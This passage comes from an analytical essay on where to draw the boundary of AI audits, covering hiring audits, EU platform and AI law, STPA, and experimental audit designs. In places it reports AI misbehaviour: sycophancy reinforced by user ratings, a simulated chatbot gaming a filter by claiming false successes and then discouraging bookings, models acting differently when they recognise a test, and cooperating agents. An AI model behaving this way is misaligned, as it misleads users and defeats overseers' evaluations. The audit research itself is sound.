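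Since January 2026, an Illinois employer commits a civil rights violation if its use of AI in employment decisions has a discriminatory effect, according to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). Unlike Local Law 144, the Illinois law makes the effect unlawful, so an employer can't comply just by publishing a ratio.

### An employment agency examined from end to end

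*Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, August 2026) is a rare audit of a whole hiring process. It examines Barcelona Activa, the city council's employment agency, which uses a commercial search platform called TalentClue to find candidates for employers. The data contained about 497,000 entries from September 2017 to September 2022, each pairing one candidate with one vacancy.

The process had seven stages. An employer sent in a vacancy, and the agency assigned it to an analyst, who turned the requirements into keywords and filters. TalentClue then searched its database and returned matching profiles. The analyst chose a shortlist, and the employer interviewed the shortlisted candidates and made the final choice.

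Overall, women were 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. If the rest were men, the impact ratio was about 0.93. Shortlisting rates for different kinds of job were less even.

| Kind of job | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary under €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| Salary €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
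| Salary over €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |

Women did as well as men when competing for part-time and low-paid jobs, but less well for full-time and better-paid ones. The process also matched women to vacancies whose minimum salary was €1,147 lower on average. Women's matches were lower paid in 15 of 20 sectors, so the kinds of work that men and women do can't explain the whole difference.

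The audit doesn't quite show what a model-only audit would miss, although Galdón-Clavell presents the gap between the fair total and these results as evidence of it, because nobody tested the model alone. The vendor didn't disclose how TalentClue matches and ranks people. The comparison that looked fair runs from registration to hiring, so it covers the analysts and employers as well as the software. Its wide boundary and limited detail make this case more like *Teal* than like a test of one component. An audit under Local Law 144 would have used different figures, since that law requires rates at the tool's own stage and for combinations of sex and race.

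The fair total, which an auditor of the final outcome would have relied on, is also the least certain of the figures. Barcelona Activa doesn't systematically track what happens after it sends a shortlist to an employer, so its records of who was hired are probably incomplete.

The differences in shortlisting are better supported, but their cause is unknown. The data don't include candidates' skills, experience or qualifications, so some of the gap may reflect differences an employer could properly consider. The significance tests probably overstate the certainty, because one person can appear in many entries. TalentClue let analysts filter candidates by sex and age, but the agency kept no record of when they did so or which profiles each search left out. An auditor who had those records could rerun old searches with and without the filters and begin to separate the software's contribution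 from the analysts'.

Results for small groups are less reliable. The process shortlisted non-binary candidates less than a third as often as men and sent none of them to an employer. But there were only 285 entries for non-binary candidates, and the process sent employers only about 0.5% of Spanish candidates' entries. At that rate, there would be about a 23% chance of sending none of the 285 even if the process treated everyone alike. The printed figures for candidates from outside the EU can't be right, because they give a forwarding rate of 0.077% for a group of 242, which works out to less than one.

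People aged 55 and over make up 15.6% of Barcelona's labour force, but the data contained none. The process might have excluded them, they might not have registered, or someone might have removed them when preparing the data. Only a comparison with the city's population revealed their absence. Comparing selection rates could not have done so, because a group with no applicants in the data has no selection rate.

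The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates also fell, from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022. Shortlisting rates for both groups roughly halved in that time, from 18% to 9%, which would by itself have reduced the gap to about 3.3 points. The rest of the fall may be a real improvement or a change in who applied. An auditor who visited only in 2017 would have described a different process from one who visited only in 2022, although the agency had no record of retraining a model or deliberately changing anything.

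Galdón-Clavell recommends continuous monitoring as well as yearly audits. She has a commercial interest in this, since she founded the audit company Eticas. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) describes the company's software for Local Law 144 audits. The changes between 2017 and 2022 still support her recommendation, and an agency could do much of the monitoring itself if it kept better records.

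### Recommender design under the Digital Services Act

*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* observes that legislators often leave the meaning of "audit" vague. The EU's Digital Services Act is more specific about what auditors of large platforms must examine. Its strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

Article 34 requires these companies to assess the systemic risks that arise from the design, functioning or use of their services. The risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health, children, and people's physical and mental well-being. A company must consider how its recommender systems, moderation, advertising and use of data influence these risks. It must assess the risks at least once a year, and before it introduces any feature likely to have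 a critical effect on those risks.

Article 35 requires the company to reduce the risks it finds with reasonable, proportionate and effective measures, which can include changing its recommender system or the design of its app. Under Article 37, an independent auditor checks each year whether the company has met this duty and its others, and gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. If the opinion isn't positive, the company has a month to explain in a report how it will follow the auditor's recommendations, or why it won't. The company chooses and pays the auditor. However, the auditor can't have sold it other services related to the audited matters in the previous year, and the fee can't depend on the result.

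This boundary is much wider than Local Law 144's. It includes people's use of the service and the harm that may follow, so it can cover the feedback between a recommender and its users. A video site with perfectly accurate predictions would still have to consider whether it was keeping children awake. Article 38 also requires these companies to offer a version of each recommender that isn't based on profiling. An auditor can compare the main feed with this version, although the people who choose it may differ from those who don't.

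Auditors have to judge whether the company met its duties, and this risks becoming a check on paperwork. Suppose that a platform reminds people to take a break after an hour, and 95% of them dismiss the reminder and continue. An auditor who checks only that the platform identified excessive use as a risk and adopted a measure against it would miss this. Article 35 requires the measure to be effective, so the auditor also has to find out what people did after they saw the reminder.

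### The European Commission's cases against TikTok

The European Commission, which enforces these duties, has examined effects of this kind in its cases against TikTok. In April 2024 it opened proceedings over TikTok Lite, an app that gave people in France and Spain points for watching videos, liking posts and inviting friends. Users could exchange the points for rewards such as vouchers. The Commission was concerned that TikTok had launched the rewards programme without first assessing its risks, including addiction. That August TikTok made a binding commitment to withdraw the programme from the EU. Testing the recommender alone would not have covered the problem, because the programme changed why people watched videos rather than how the app chose them.

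In February 2026 the European Commission announced a preliminary finding about TikTok's main app. It objected to the combination of endless scrolling, automatic playback, notifications and a highly personalised recommender. It said that TikTok had not adequately assessed how these features could harm users and had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long children spent on the app at night and how often people opened it. The Commission also doubted that TikTok's screen-time tools worked, since people could easily dismiss them, and suggested that the company might need to change the basic design of the service. TikTok rejected the preliminary findings, which are not a ruling that it broke the law.

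The finding concerns the combined effect of the recommender, automatic playback and notifications on the same person. An auditor could give separate favourable opinions on the recommender's accuracy, the existence of parental controls and the documentation of risks without measuring that combined effect. Platforms already have the records needed for the measures the Commission named, such as night-time use and how often people open the app. An auditor could request these measures every year and compare them before and after each design change.

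### Models and systems in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets separate duties for providers of AI models and AI systems. A general-purpose model, such as the one behind a chatbot, becomes part of a system when someone adds other components, such as a user interface. The model's provider must document it, publish a summary of its training content, and inform the companies that build on it. If the model poses a systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, the provider must also evaluate it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

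Under the EU AI Act, the duties that apply to an AI system depend mainly on what people use it for. The Act classes hiring as a high-risk use, so the provider of a hiring system must manage its risks, design it for human oversight and monitor it after sale. The provider can assess its own compliance without an outside auditor. Legislators have postponed these duties until December 2027.

The Act does address loops, requiring high-risk systems that keep learning in use to be designed to reduce the risk that their biased outputs will influence their later inputs. But the provider doesn't need a new assessment for changes that it planned and documented in the original one. A company could therefore retrain a hiring tool every week under a single assessment, as long as the changes stayed within its plan. As with the weekly chat assistant, small changes could add up unless the plan also limited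 the total change.

Monitoring is also harder when one company supplies a system and another uses it. As Galdón-Clavell points out, the Act makes the provider responsible for a monitoring plan, but the organisation that uses the system creates much of the data on applications, filters and shortlists. In Barcelona the vendor knew how the search worked and the agency knew whom its analysts had shortlisted, so neither could have repeated the whole audit from its own records alone.

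## How to choose the boundary of an audit

Legislators set most of the boundary for audits of hiring tools and large platforms. An auditor who is free to choose the boundary has to work out which parts of a loop could make a test result misleading. In each of these ten cases, a test of one part was a poor guide to the whole.

| Case | Component tested | Part left out | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
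| Video site retrained every week | Accuracy on held-out visitors | Viewers' reaction to promotion | Response: predictions raise the viewing they predict |
| Pricing agents | One agent setting prices as a monopolist | A rival's reactions | Response: each agent adjusts to the other |
| Best of 27 leaderboard variants | The winner's score | The 26 losers | Selection: the winner was partly lucky |
| Patched release candidates | The same safety test, repeated | Earlier failures and the patches | Selection: some patches fit only the test |
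| GPT-4o update | Single training changes, then the finished model | How the reward signals combined, and whether ratings reflected benefit | Composition, and selection by approval |
| Chatbot with a few susceptible users | Answers to standard questions | What the product tells the model about each user | Composition: a description of the user changes the advice |
| Two fair advertisers | Each advertiser's bids | The rule for choosing between bids | Composition: one advertiser displaces the other unevenly |
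| Consultancy made of agents | One agent with the whole task | The division of work | Composition: narrow roles lose the ethical concerns |
| OpenAI's hacking evaluation | Agents meant to work alone | Messages between agents, and habits from training | Composition: agents pool their efforts |
| Hiring in three stages | Each tool's impact ratio | The other stages | Composition: small gaps multiply |

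"Response" means that people, markets or other systems change their behaviour because of the model. These cases all went wrong, so they can't show how often tests of a model mislead. Not all of them call for a wider boundary. For example, the flattery in the GPT-4o update was a property of the finished model, so OpenAI could have looked for it by testing the model.

### When a model-only audit is enough

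Suppose a bank wants to claim that its new chatbot misleads no more than 2% of customers. An auditor tests the model, finds errors in 1% of its answers, and accepts the claim. But the chatbot misleads 5% of customers.

| What someone measures | Error rate | Reason for the increase |
|---|---|---|
| The model on the test questions | 1% | |
| The model on new questions of the same kind | 1.5% | The bank had kept whichever version did best on the test |
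| The model with the bank's search tool | 3.5% | The tool sometimes supplies outdated pages |
| The chatbot after six months | 5% | Customers have come to trust it and ask harder questions |

The same steps can be written for any system. Let $\hat s$ be the model's test score, $s$ its true error rate on such questions, and $f$ the auditor's rule for predicting the system's error rate from the model's. (The auditor of the bank simply assumes that the two are equal.) Let $H(\theta,E)$ be the error rate of a system containing model $\theta$ in surroundings $E$, where $E_0$ is the surroundings before release and $E_\theta$ is what they become afterwards. The auditor's prediction is then wrong by

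$$H(\theta,E_\theta)-f(\hat s)=[H(\theta,E_\theta)-H(\theta,E_0)]+[H(\theta,E_0)-f(s)]+[f(s)-f(\hat s)]$$

For the bank, this is 1.5 + 2 + 0.5 = 4 percentage points. The brackets measure response, composition and error in the test score, which includes the effect of selection. A model-only audit therefore supports a claim about the system under three conditions, provided that the test itself is sound and large enough:

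1. The environment does not respond materially to the model.
2. Component effects combine predictably.
3. The test did not steer selection.

A response is material if it could use up the margin between the test result and the claim's limit. For the bank, that margin is one percentage point. If a condition fails, the claim may still be true because an error in one bracket can cancel an error in another, but an auditor can't count on that.

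A model that reads handwritten postcodes barely changes its environment, because people don't alter their handwriting to suit it, whereas a spam filter leads senders to rewrite their messages to get past it. The environment can also respond to a model without causing prediction errors. The video site's settled model predicted viewing correctly on average while doubling the amount of viewing, so a test could support a claim about the model's accuracy but not about its effect on viewers.

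Component effects can combine predictably without being independent. If an auditor knows that 20 steps always fail together, the failure rate of one step is also the failure rate of the whole job. The agents' effects in the consultancy and the software team did not combine predictably, because tests of single agents couldn't show how a better model would change the groups' behaviour.

A test affects which model is selected whenever someone uses its result to train, patch, choose or release a model. Keeping the questions out of the training data does not prevent this. *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. OpenAI had access to the problems and many of the answers. Even without training on the problems, a developer with that access could use them to choose among versions of a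 model.

Even a claim about the model alone can need evidence from outside it. Manheim and colleagues note that tampering with training data can leave no visible trace in the finished model, and they want auditors to examine how the model was made as well as the model itself. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam warns that developers are losing the ability to evaluate models that believe nobody is watching.

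### Where auditors draw the line now

Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, reviewed publications on AI audits that look beyond the model. They started with 4,259 documents and kept 58. That share is misleadingly low because 1,443 of the documents were duplicates and the search terms could also match papers about using AI to audit something else.

They sorted the audits by integration site, the place where the parts under examination meet.

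| Integration site | What the boundary contains | Example from a hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Between components | Two or more parts of one AI system, such as its data and its model | Whether patient records reach a diagnostic model in the wrong format |
| Between a system and its environment | One AI system and the workplace or society around it | How doctors use the system's advice when deciding whom to treat first |
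| Between systems | Two or more AI systems | How one company's language model summarises records for another system that predicts risk |

Davis and colleagues found that 65.5% of the documents they examined proposed an audit approach rather than applying an existing one. Some audits covered less than their stated boundary. For example, one was presented as an audit of systems for diagnosing melanoma but measured only the accuracy of the models.

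In practice, auditors' access seems to determine much of the boundary. In one review, nearly three-quarters of the audits were internal, and only about a quarter discussed outside vendors' involvement. Model suppliers rarely worked with the companies that build on their models to trace faults from one company to the other. The review's searches ended in November 2024, so it misses most of the recent work on groups of agents.

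Stating what an audit leaves out is a practice from the review that would be easy to copy. The auditors of Pymetrics, a hiring platform, limited their work to one product and argued that saying what they were not auditing mattered as much as saying what they were. Readers who know what was left out can at least judge whether the omission matters.

### One company's component is another's application

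Neumann and Singh (2026) point out in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* that one company's component can be another's application. This complicates the approach of testing each component and then the application that contains them. For example, a company may sell a service that checks posts for banned content. For that company, the service is an application made of a model, filters and queues for human review, but for a social network that buys it, the service is one component.

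They call the interactions along such a chain a cascade. In their example, an employee tells a workplace support chatbot, "I'm feeling overwhelmed." A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights. Another company's AI service classifies the case as a mental health crisis, a server supplies a crisis response plan, and a language model writes a therapeutic reply. The employer ends up with a formal report because the employee mentioned a moment of stress.

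Every component might pass its own test. An auditor of the finished application could see that the response was excessive, but not whether the database, the classifier or the crisis plan was mainly responsible. Neumann and Singh therefore want auditors to trace these interactions as well as test models. Their example is hypothetical, and they don't measure how often cascades cause harm. But the example shows why a diagram of the components can't determine the boundary, since companies at different points in the chain would draw different diagrams. An auditor can choose the boundary in at least four ways, which work best together.

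### Start from the claim or the harm

The security company Trail of Bits told the US government in 2023 that auditors should measure an AI system against verifiable claims about what it is supposed to do, not narrow benchmarks. It also recommended defining an operational design domain, a term from self-driving cars for the conditions in which a system is meant to work.

The wording of the claim being audited determines much of the boundary. "The video scorer gives men and women similar scores" is a claim about one tool, and the tool's scores may be enough to check it. Checking "Women who apply are as likely to be hired as men" requires data on every stage of hiring, including the human interviews. If nobody has made a claim, the auditor can start from a harm and work backwards to whatever could cause or prevent it.

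Setting the audit's boundary by the claims being audited is simple and keeps irrelevant material out. However, the company usually writes those claims, and it can write them narrowly enough to pass.

### Map control and feedback

The engineer Nancy Leveson devised System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a four-step method for finding hazards that arise from how parts interact, even when no part has broken.

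1. Name the losses that people want to avoid, the conditions that could lead to them, and a provisional system boundary.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives instructions and what feedback comes back. A controller can be an algorithm, a person or an organisation, as *From Silos to Systems* (2024) explains.
3. For each instruction, ask whether harm could follow from failing to give it, giving it, giving it at the wrong time, or applying it for too long or too short a time.
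4. Ask why that might happen, for example because feedback is missing or because a controller has a mistaken picture of the system.

In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) applied STPA to an AI company's internal use of an agent, with the company inside the boundary and the internet outside it. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) adds that mistakes of timing and duration could be especially hard to overcome, because people and AI systems can work at very different speeds.

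*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) combines STPA with two related methods to study a typical AI developer that uses coding agents. It draws the boundary around the organisation. It treats losses to society as a separate, higher level, because mixing the levels would have made the analysis too diffuse to produce requirements anyone could act on.

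Carlucci and colleagues find that delay can make a monitor's warning useless, even if the monitor spots every problem and the model passes every test. Anthropic and OpenAI describe reviewing their coding agents' work after a session ends, so a warning may arrive after staff have merged the agent's code. Carlucci and colleagues also describe how safeguards could weaken together as staff grant exceptions, remove alerts that rarely fire, and review more code in the same amount of time. Each change may be reasonable, but all of them reduce protection.

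The map helps an auditor choose a boundary by showing which decisions and feedback channels lie between a model and a harm. But Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that other analysts would plausibly draw different boundaries and find different hazards. They also worked from public documents, so they couldn't check whether the problems they identified occur in practice.

### Disturb an element and watch the loop

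After mapping the elements that might matter, an auditor can run experiments to help find out which ones do. Under Flint's definition, an optimising system recovers from disturbances, so the auditor can change one element and see whether the rest of the loop undoes the change.

Suppose 10% of an assistant's answers flatter the user. Engineers reduce this to 4%, but over the next four weekly releases it rises to 6%, 8%, 9% and 10%. Something outside the model may be restoring the flattery. To check, the engineers need a second copy of the assistant that they retrain in the same way but without the original correction. If that copy is still at 10%, the loop has undone the whole correction. If it has risen to 16%, the two copies are still six points apart, and both have become more flattering for some other reason.

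The engineers can then repeat the correction while keeping new user ratings out of training. If flattery now stays at 4%, the ratings are part of the cause and belong inside the boundary. If it still returns, the auditor has to look elsewhere, perhaps at the managers who choose which version to release.

A loop can also learn a different harmful behaviour when one is blocked. When a filter stopped the simulated booking chatbot from learning to claim false successes, the chatbot learned to talk people out of booking. An auditor who measured only false claims would have concluded that the problem was solved, so it's important to measure the harm as well as the element that changed.

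The test has practical limits. A month of observation can't rule out a loop that runs every quarter. It's also wrong to make a product worse for real users just to see what happens, so auditors should disturb it in a way that ought to reduce harm, or run the test on a copy that the public can't reach.

### Ask whose interests the line excludes

The planning theorist Werner Ulrich argued in the 1980s that every study of a system depends on judgements about what to leave out, and that these judgements favour some people over others. In his method, boundary critique, the analyst asks who benefits from the system, who controls it, whose knowledge counts, and who speaks for people who are affected but not involved. The analyst answers each question twice, once for how things are and once for how they should be.

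Research on fair algorithms includes a similar idea. Selbst and colleagues named the "framing trap", which *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research* (2021) quotes as "failure to model the entire system" to which a social standard such as fairness will apply. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) describes their ripple effect trap, in which designers overlook how a new technology changes behaviour and values in the social system it enters.

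These questions can reveal people the measurements miss, such as the new mothers who never saw the job advert or the people aged 55 and over who were absent from Barcelona's hiring data.

These questions are better used to check a boundary that the auditor has drawn by other means, particularly if the company under audit wrote the claims. An auditor can't use them to determine how large a harm is or which of several neglected groups to study first.

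### The four ways applied to the GPT-4o update

In this case, an auditor who starts from the harm to ChatGPT's users would include long conversations and the memory feature, and could leave out risks such as theft of the model's weights.

The control map would add the people and measurements that shaped the model. The managers who decided on the release mostly received feedback about ratings and usage, both of which can improve when a chatbot flatters people. The boundary therefore has to include the launch decision, the usage targets behind it, and the weights given to the reward signals.

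OpenAI unintentionally carried out a disturbance test when it withdrew the update. It returned to a warmer tone six months later, as one would expect if business targets were part of the loop, but this is weak evidence because warmth isn't the same as flattery and there was no comparison group. A better test would train two versions, one with the thumbs ratings and one without, and follow both through several releases.

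An audit boundary can exclude the interests of people at risk of a mental health crisis. Even a thousand times as many crises as the nearly 50 that the New York Times found would hardly have changed average satisfaction among hundreds of millions of users. Relatives may notice a problem before the user does, but they can't rate the AI's responses, so the auditor would need other evidence, such as complaints or reports from doctors.

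This boundary would exclude rival chatbots. They may have influenced OpenAI's targets, but an auditor can examine the targets and their effects without auditing the rivals.

### When to stop

An auditor can stop widening the boundary when nothing outside it could plausibly reverse the finding. If something outside could reverse the finding and the auditor can't include it, they should narrow the claim.

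Suppose a company claims that its assistant encourages delusions in no more than 5% of test conversations with users who show signs of them. The auditor tests the model without its memory feature and finds a rate of 2%, which leaves a margin of three percentage points. Sampling error could account for half a point. The auditor estimates from earlier products that memory could add up to one point and each monthly update up to 0.7. Subtracting sampling error and memory leaves 1.5 points for updates, so the finding holds for two updates but not for three.

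The auditor could then include memory in the boundary by repeating the test with memory switched on. If the rate is 2.2%, the margin is 2.8 points, or 2.3 after allowing for sampling error, and the finding holds for three updates. If the company won't allow this test, the auditor can still report on the assistant without memory, as long as they state that limit prominently.

The rule depends on the estimates, which may be poor. Before the attack on Hugging Face, someone might have put the effect of communication between agents at zero, although OpenAI's training records already contained evidence of it. If there is no evidence that an effect is limited, the auditor should treat its size as unknown and either investigate the effect or exclude it from the claim. This keeps the search from going on forever, because the auditor can always narrow the claim. If the claim becomes too narrow to be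 useful to the people relying on it, the auditor should decline to give an opinion.

### Objections to wide audits

Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that widening an evaluation from a model to a system, and then to several agents, introduces many more sources of variance. Wider measurements are therefore noisier, but a narrow measurement can be precise and still measure the wrong quantity.

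Suppose a model test has a standard error of half a percentage point but leaves out effects worth four points, while a trial of the whole system includes every effect but has a standard error of three points. The typical (root mean square) error is about four points for the model test and three for the trial, so the trial is more accurate. If the missing effects were worth only one point, the model test's typical error would be about 1.1 points, making it much more accurate than the trial. Asking the model more questions would reduce the half-point standard error but wouldn't capture the missing effects. An auditor who can run both should use the trial to estimate the total harm and the model tests to help find its cause.

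Another objection is that a wide audit blurs responsibility. The review by Davis and colleagues supports this. Fewer than half of the documents used the word "auditor", and nearly two-thirds described several parties sharing the work, often without specifying who led it or was accountable for the result. Some of those parties also developed the system being audited.

An auditor can examine several parties together without holding them jointly responsible, by writing a separate finding for each party about the decisions it controls. Wide audits can also reveal existing confusion about responsibility that testing a model can't, such as uncertainty over who has the authority to switch it off. In developers' published documents, Carlucci and colleagues found four important tasks with no named person or team in charge, including pausing or restricting a system, though the companies may have assigned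 these tasks internally.

The last objection is that a wide audit has no natural end, because every system is part of a larger one. Mökander, Curl and Kshirsagar (2024), in *A Blueprint for Auditing Generative AI*, propose separate audits of a developer's governance, its model, and the applications that use the model. They accept that auditors could add more layers, such as the governance of every company that builds an application, but they stop at three to keep the work feasible. Three layers are a reasonable default for a whole industry, but an auditor checking a particular claim can use the stopping rule, which may require fewer or more.

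Wide analysis can also take less work than it sounds. Mylius describes a Google pilot in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, used STPA to look for faults in the company's services. According to the pilot's report, the faults they found "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents" if they had done the analysis earlier. Google may have been generous in assessing its own pilot, and results from running online services may not carry over to AI development.

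### Why models still need their own audits

Model-level audits are still useful. If a thousand products use the same model, one audit can find a fault before it reaches any of them, and the developer may be able to fix it once. If only the products were audited, companies would find the same fault repeatedly, and often they couldn't repair it. Some problems also start with the model's developer. Mökander and colleagues give the example of how a developer obtains its training data, which the makers of later applications can't control.

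Mökander and colleagues recommend that model audits test traits that matter socially, that auditors can measure, and that are "predictably transferable", meaning their effects carry over to later applications. One such trait is how easily someone can extract training data from a model. They cite work in which researchers recovered images from the training data of image generators. If a model has memorised private photographs, every copy contains them, whatever application it is part of.

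The case for drawing the boundary at the model is strongest for open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. Once a developer has published the weights, it usually can't see how people use them, make everyone keep a filter, or recall the copies. It may have no user records to give an auditor. Neumann and Singh point out that open weights let outsiders examine the model itself, while the software that other companies build around it may remain closed. No auditor could include every system built on the model, since many don't exist yet, so the audit's claim has to be about the model.

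If a developer plans to release a model's weights, the auditor should test whether anyone with a stated budget for further training could make the model give substantial help with building a weapon. Whether the model refuses dangerous requests matters less, because someone can retrain it to comply. The auditor would have to spend something like the stated budget trying to get that help from the model. Success would be strong evidence against releasing the weights, since the developer couldn't rely on controls around the model to prevent others from doing the same. Failure would be weaker evidence in favour of release, because someone else might try a better method.

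Later inventions can also change what an unmodified model can do. Manheim and colleagues describe how people had assumed that text-only language models couldn't carry out multi-step projects. In early 2023, programs such as AutoGPT used multiple copies of a model to carry out such projects, and no earlier internal audit had tested for this. A company that runs a model on its own servers can respond to a discovery like this by restricting access. For open weights, the audit before release is the developer's last chance to act on what it learns, so the developer should require a wider safety margin before publishing them.

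## What an audit of a whole optimisation loop examines

A company that runs a model on its own servers can keep changing it after an audit. The company that retrains its assistant weekly, for example, releases a new version every Monday, so an auditor of its loop has to test the process that produces those versions. The company might claim that six months of retraining will leave users no worse off than if it had stopped with January's release.

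### A plan for the weekly assistant

The auditor can divide this claim into six parts and decide, before seeing any results, what would count as failure in each. The limits in this plan are only examples.

| What the auditor examines | Evidence | Test | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The real objective and its proxy | Weights of the reward signals, launch criteria, managers' targets | Specialists judge 500 pairs of answers without seeing users' ratings | The reward model prefers the worse answer in more than 10% of pairs |
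| The origin of the feedback | A log linking each rating to a user, an answer and a release | Trace 300 random ratings; count ratings per user | The company can't trace ten or more, or 1% of users supplied over a quarter of all ratings |
| Discarded variants and failed tests | A register of every training run, score and patch | Compare the register with the computing bill | The company can't explain some of the computing time |
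| Changes across updates | A copy of every release | Put the same new questions to all of them | Flattery is more than two points above January's rate |
| Effects on users | A random group that stayed on January's release | Survey both groups after six months | Signs of dependence are more than one point commoner with the newer releases |
| Power to stop the loop | Names of those with authority, records of past incidents | An unannounced drill | Sunday's training run starts anyway |

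For the first item, the auditor needs the actual weights as well as a description of the aim. Cen and Alur's *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* describes how Facebook's News Feed in about 2017 gave a "reaction", such as an angry face, five times the weight of a like. The company's data scientists found that posts which drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and low-quality news. Facebook didn't detect the problem until 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. An auditor who read the weights in 2017 could hardly have predicted these effects, but could have asked the company to justify the fivefold weight.

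The log of ratings matters because Sunday's run learns only from people who press the buttons. If 1% of users supply 30% of the ratings, the company may be fitting the assistant to a small group with unusual tastes. The log also lets staff remove the ratings that a faulty release collected. Without the log, they could restore last week's model, but the bad ratings would stay in the training data and the next run would learn from them again.

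Auditors need the register of runs because picking the best of many runs inflates the winner's score, and they shouldn't have to take the register on trust. If it lists 40 runs of about 500 hours each on the company's chips, but the bill shows 30,000 hours, the unexplained time is enough for 20 more runs. If crashed runs account for the difference, the company should be able to show it.

Comparing every release with the January release catches small weekly rises in flattery that add up. With 1,000 questions and a flattery rate near 10%, the standard error is about one percentage point, so a comparison with the previous week's release would usually miss a rise of half a point. The auditor should use the same grader for all the releases, since a newer grader might be more or less strict.

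For the drill, the auditor gets a senior manager's approval, then tells the duty staff on a Saturday that someone has corrupted the week's ratings and sees whether anyone stops Sunday's run. The auditor can't learn this from written procedures. OpenAI had on-call staff in June 2026, and they advised against stopping the message-board evaluation.

### Keeping some users out of the loop

The fifth item requires people the loop has not affected. The company has to pick a group of users at random and keep them on January's release, apart from urgent repairs that everyone gets. Setting aside some users' ratings, as in the held-out test of the video site, isn't enough, because those users still receive whatever the loop produces.

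Suppose that after six months 2,000 people in each group complete a questionnaire about dependence on the assistant. In the group with January's release, 120 show signs of dependence (6%). Among the exposed users, who had the weekly releases, 160 do (8%). The difference is two percentage points, and its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.06\times0.94}{2000}+\frac{0.08\times0.92}{2000}}\approx0.008$$

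or 0.8 points. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about 0.4 to 3.6 points. Retraining probably increased dependence, but the auditor can't tell whether the increase is above or below the plan's limit of one point.

The verdict then depends on who has the burden of proof. Cen and Alur treat an audit as a statistical test whose starting assumption works like a legal presumption. If the auditor presumes that the company complies, the company passes, because an increase of half a point is still consistent with the data. If the auditor presumes that it doesn't comply, the company fails, because it hasn't ruled out an increase of three points. With 20,000 people in each group and the same percentages, the interval would be 1.5 to 2.5 points, and the company would fail under either presumption.

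The presumption also affects how much evidence the company will want to provide. If auditors presume compliance, a company benefits from small samples and wide intervals. Cen and Alur make this criticism of New York's hiring law, which leaves the presumption unstated. When a company makes a claim about its own product, it seems reasonable to put the burden of proof on the company, which controls the data and can easily enlarge the groups.

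The confidence interval covers only sampling error. If each group had 2,500 members and 500 in each didn't answer, the missing answers could account for the whole difference between the groups. The true rate would be 7.6% in both if 14% of the missing people in the January group and 6% of those in the other group were dependent. This could happen, since people who dislike the January release might be less willing to answer questions about it. The auditor should therefore follow up some of the missing people, including those who have stopped using the assistant.

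Checking too often also raises the risk of a false alarm. If the auditor surveyed fresh samples every week for 26 weeks and judged each 95% interval separately, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 74%, even if retraining had no effect. Choosing one date in advance avoids this increase. If the auditor also wants weekly checks to stop serious harm early, each one needs a much stricter threshold.

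### Experiments through users' browsers

Even without the company's help, an auditor can change what some people see by altering web pages in those people's browsers. In *Sociotechnical Audits*, Lam, Pandit and colleagues (2023) used this method to study targeted advertising. They define a sociotechnical audit as one that tests both the algorithm and its users. Auditors vary the algorithm's inputs and observe its output, then vary what users see and observe how they respond.

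Participants installed a browser extension that recorded their adverts for a week. In the second week, the extension replaced each person's adverts with those meant for a randomly chosen partner. This removed the targeting but kept the adverts realistic, since the advertising system had sent them to someone else. The researchers surveyed participants at the end of each week, and 244 people completed the study.

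After the swap, participants' average interest in the adverts they had seen fell from 3.89 to 2.74 on a seven-point scale, so targeting seemed to work. But participants had also rated some of their partner's adverts before the swap, and after a week of exposure their interest in such adverts was about 17% higher, while interest in their own adverts fell by 1.6%. Part of the apparent benefit of targeting may therefore come from familiarity. An audit of the algorithm alone would have missed this effect because it occurred in the users.

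The evidence for the drop is stronger than the evidence for the adjustment. In the researchers' overall statistical model of the ratings, the change from the first week to the second had a significant effect only on whether people recognised adverts, not on their interest in them. Everyone's adverts were swapped in the same week, so there was no comparison group without the swap, although the ratings of people's own adverts provide a partial check. Of the 402 people who set up the extension, 39% didn't finish. The extension worked only on computers, so participants probably still saw their usual adverts on their phones, which would have weakened the swap. Lam and colleagues suggest that later audits run for four weeks or longer.

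Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) added the missing comparison group in a later experiment, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, published in *Science*. They changed the order of posts on X during the 2024 presidential campaign. A 2024 preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, gives the details.

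A language model scored each political post for eight attitudes, such as animosity towards the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between parties. A post that expressed at least four of them counted as hostile. One experiment, with 727 people, moved hostile posts down the feed. The other, with 529 people, added more of them. Each had a randomly chosen control group whose feed stayed the same. The treatment began after three days without changes and lasted seven days.

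The table gives the difference between treated and control groups, with 95% confidence intervals. Participants rated both warmth and anger from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Hostile posts moved down | Hostile posts added |
|---|---|---|
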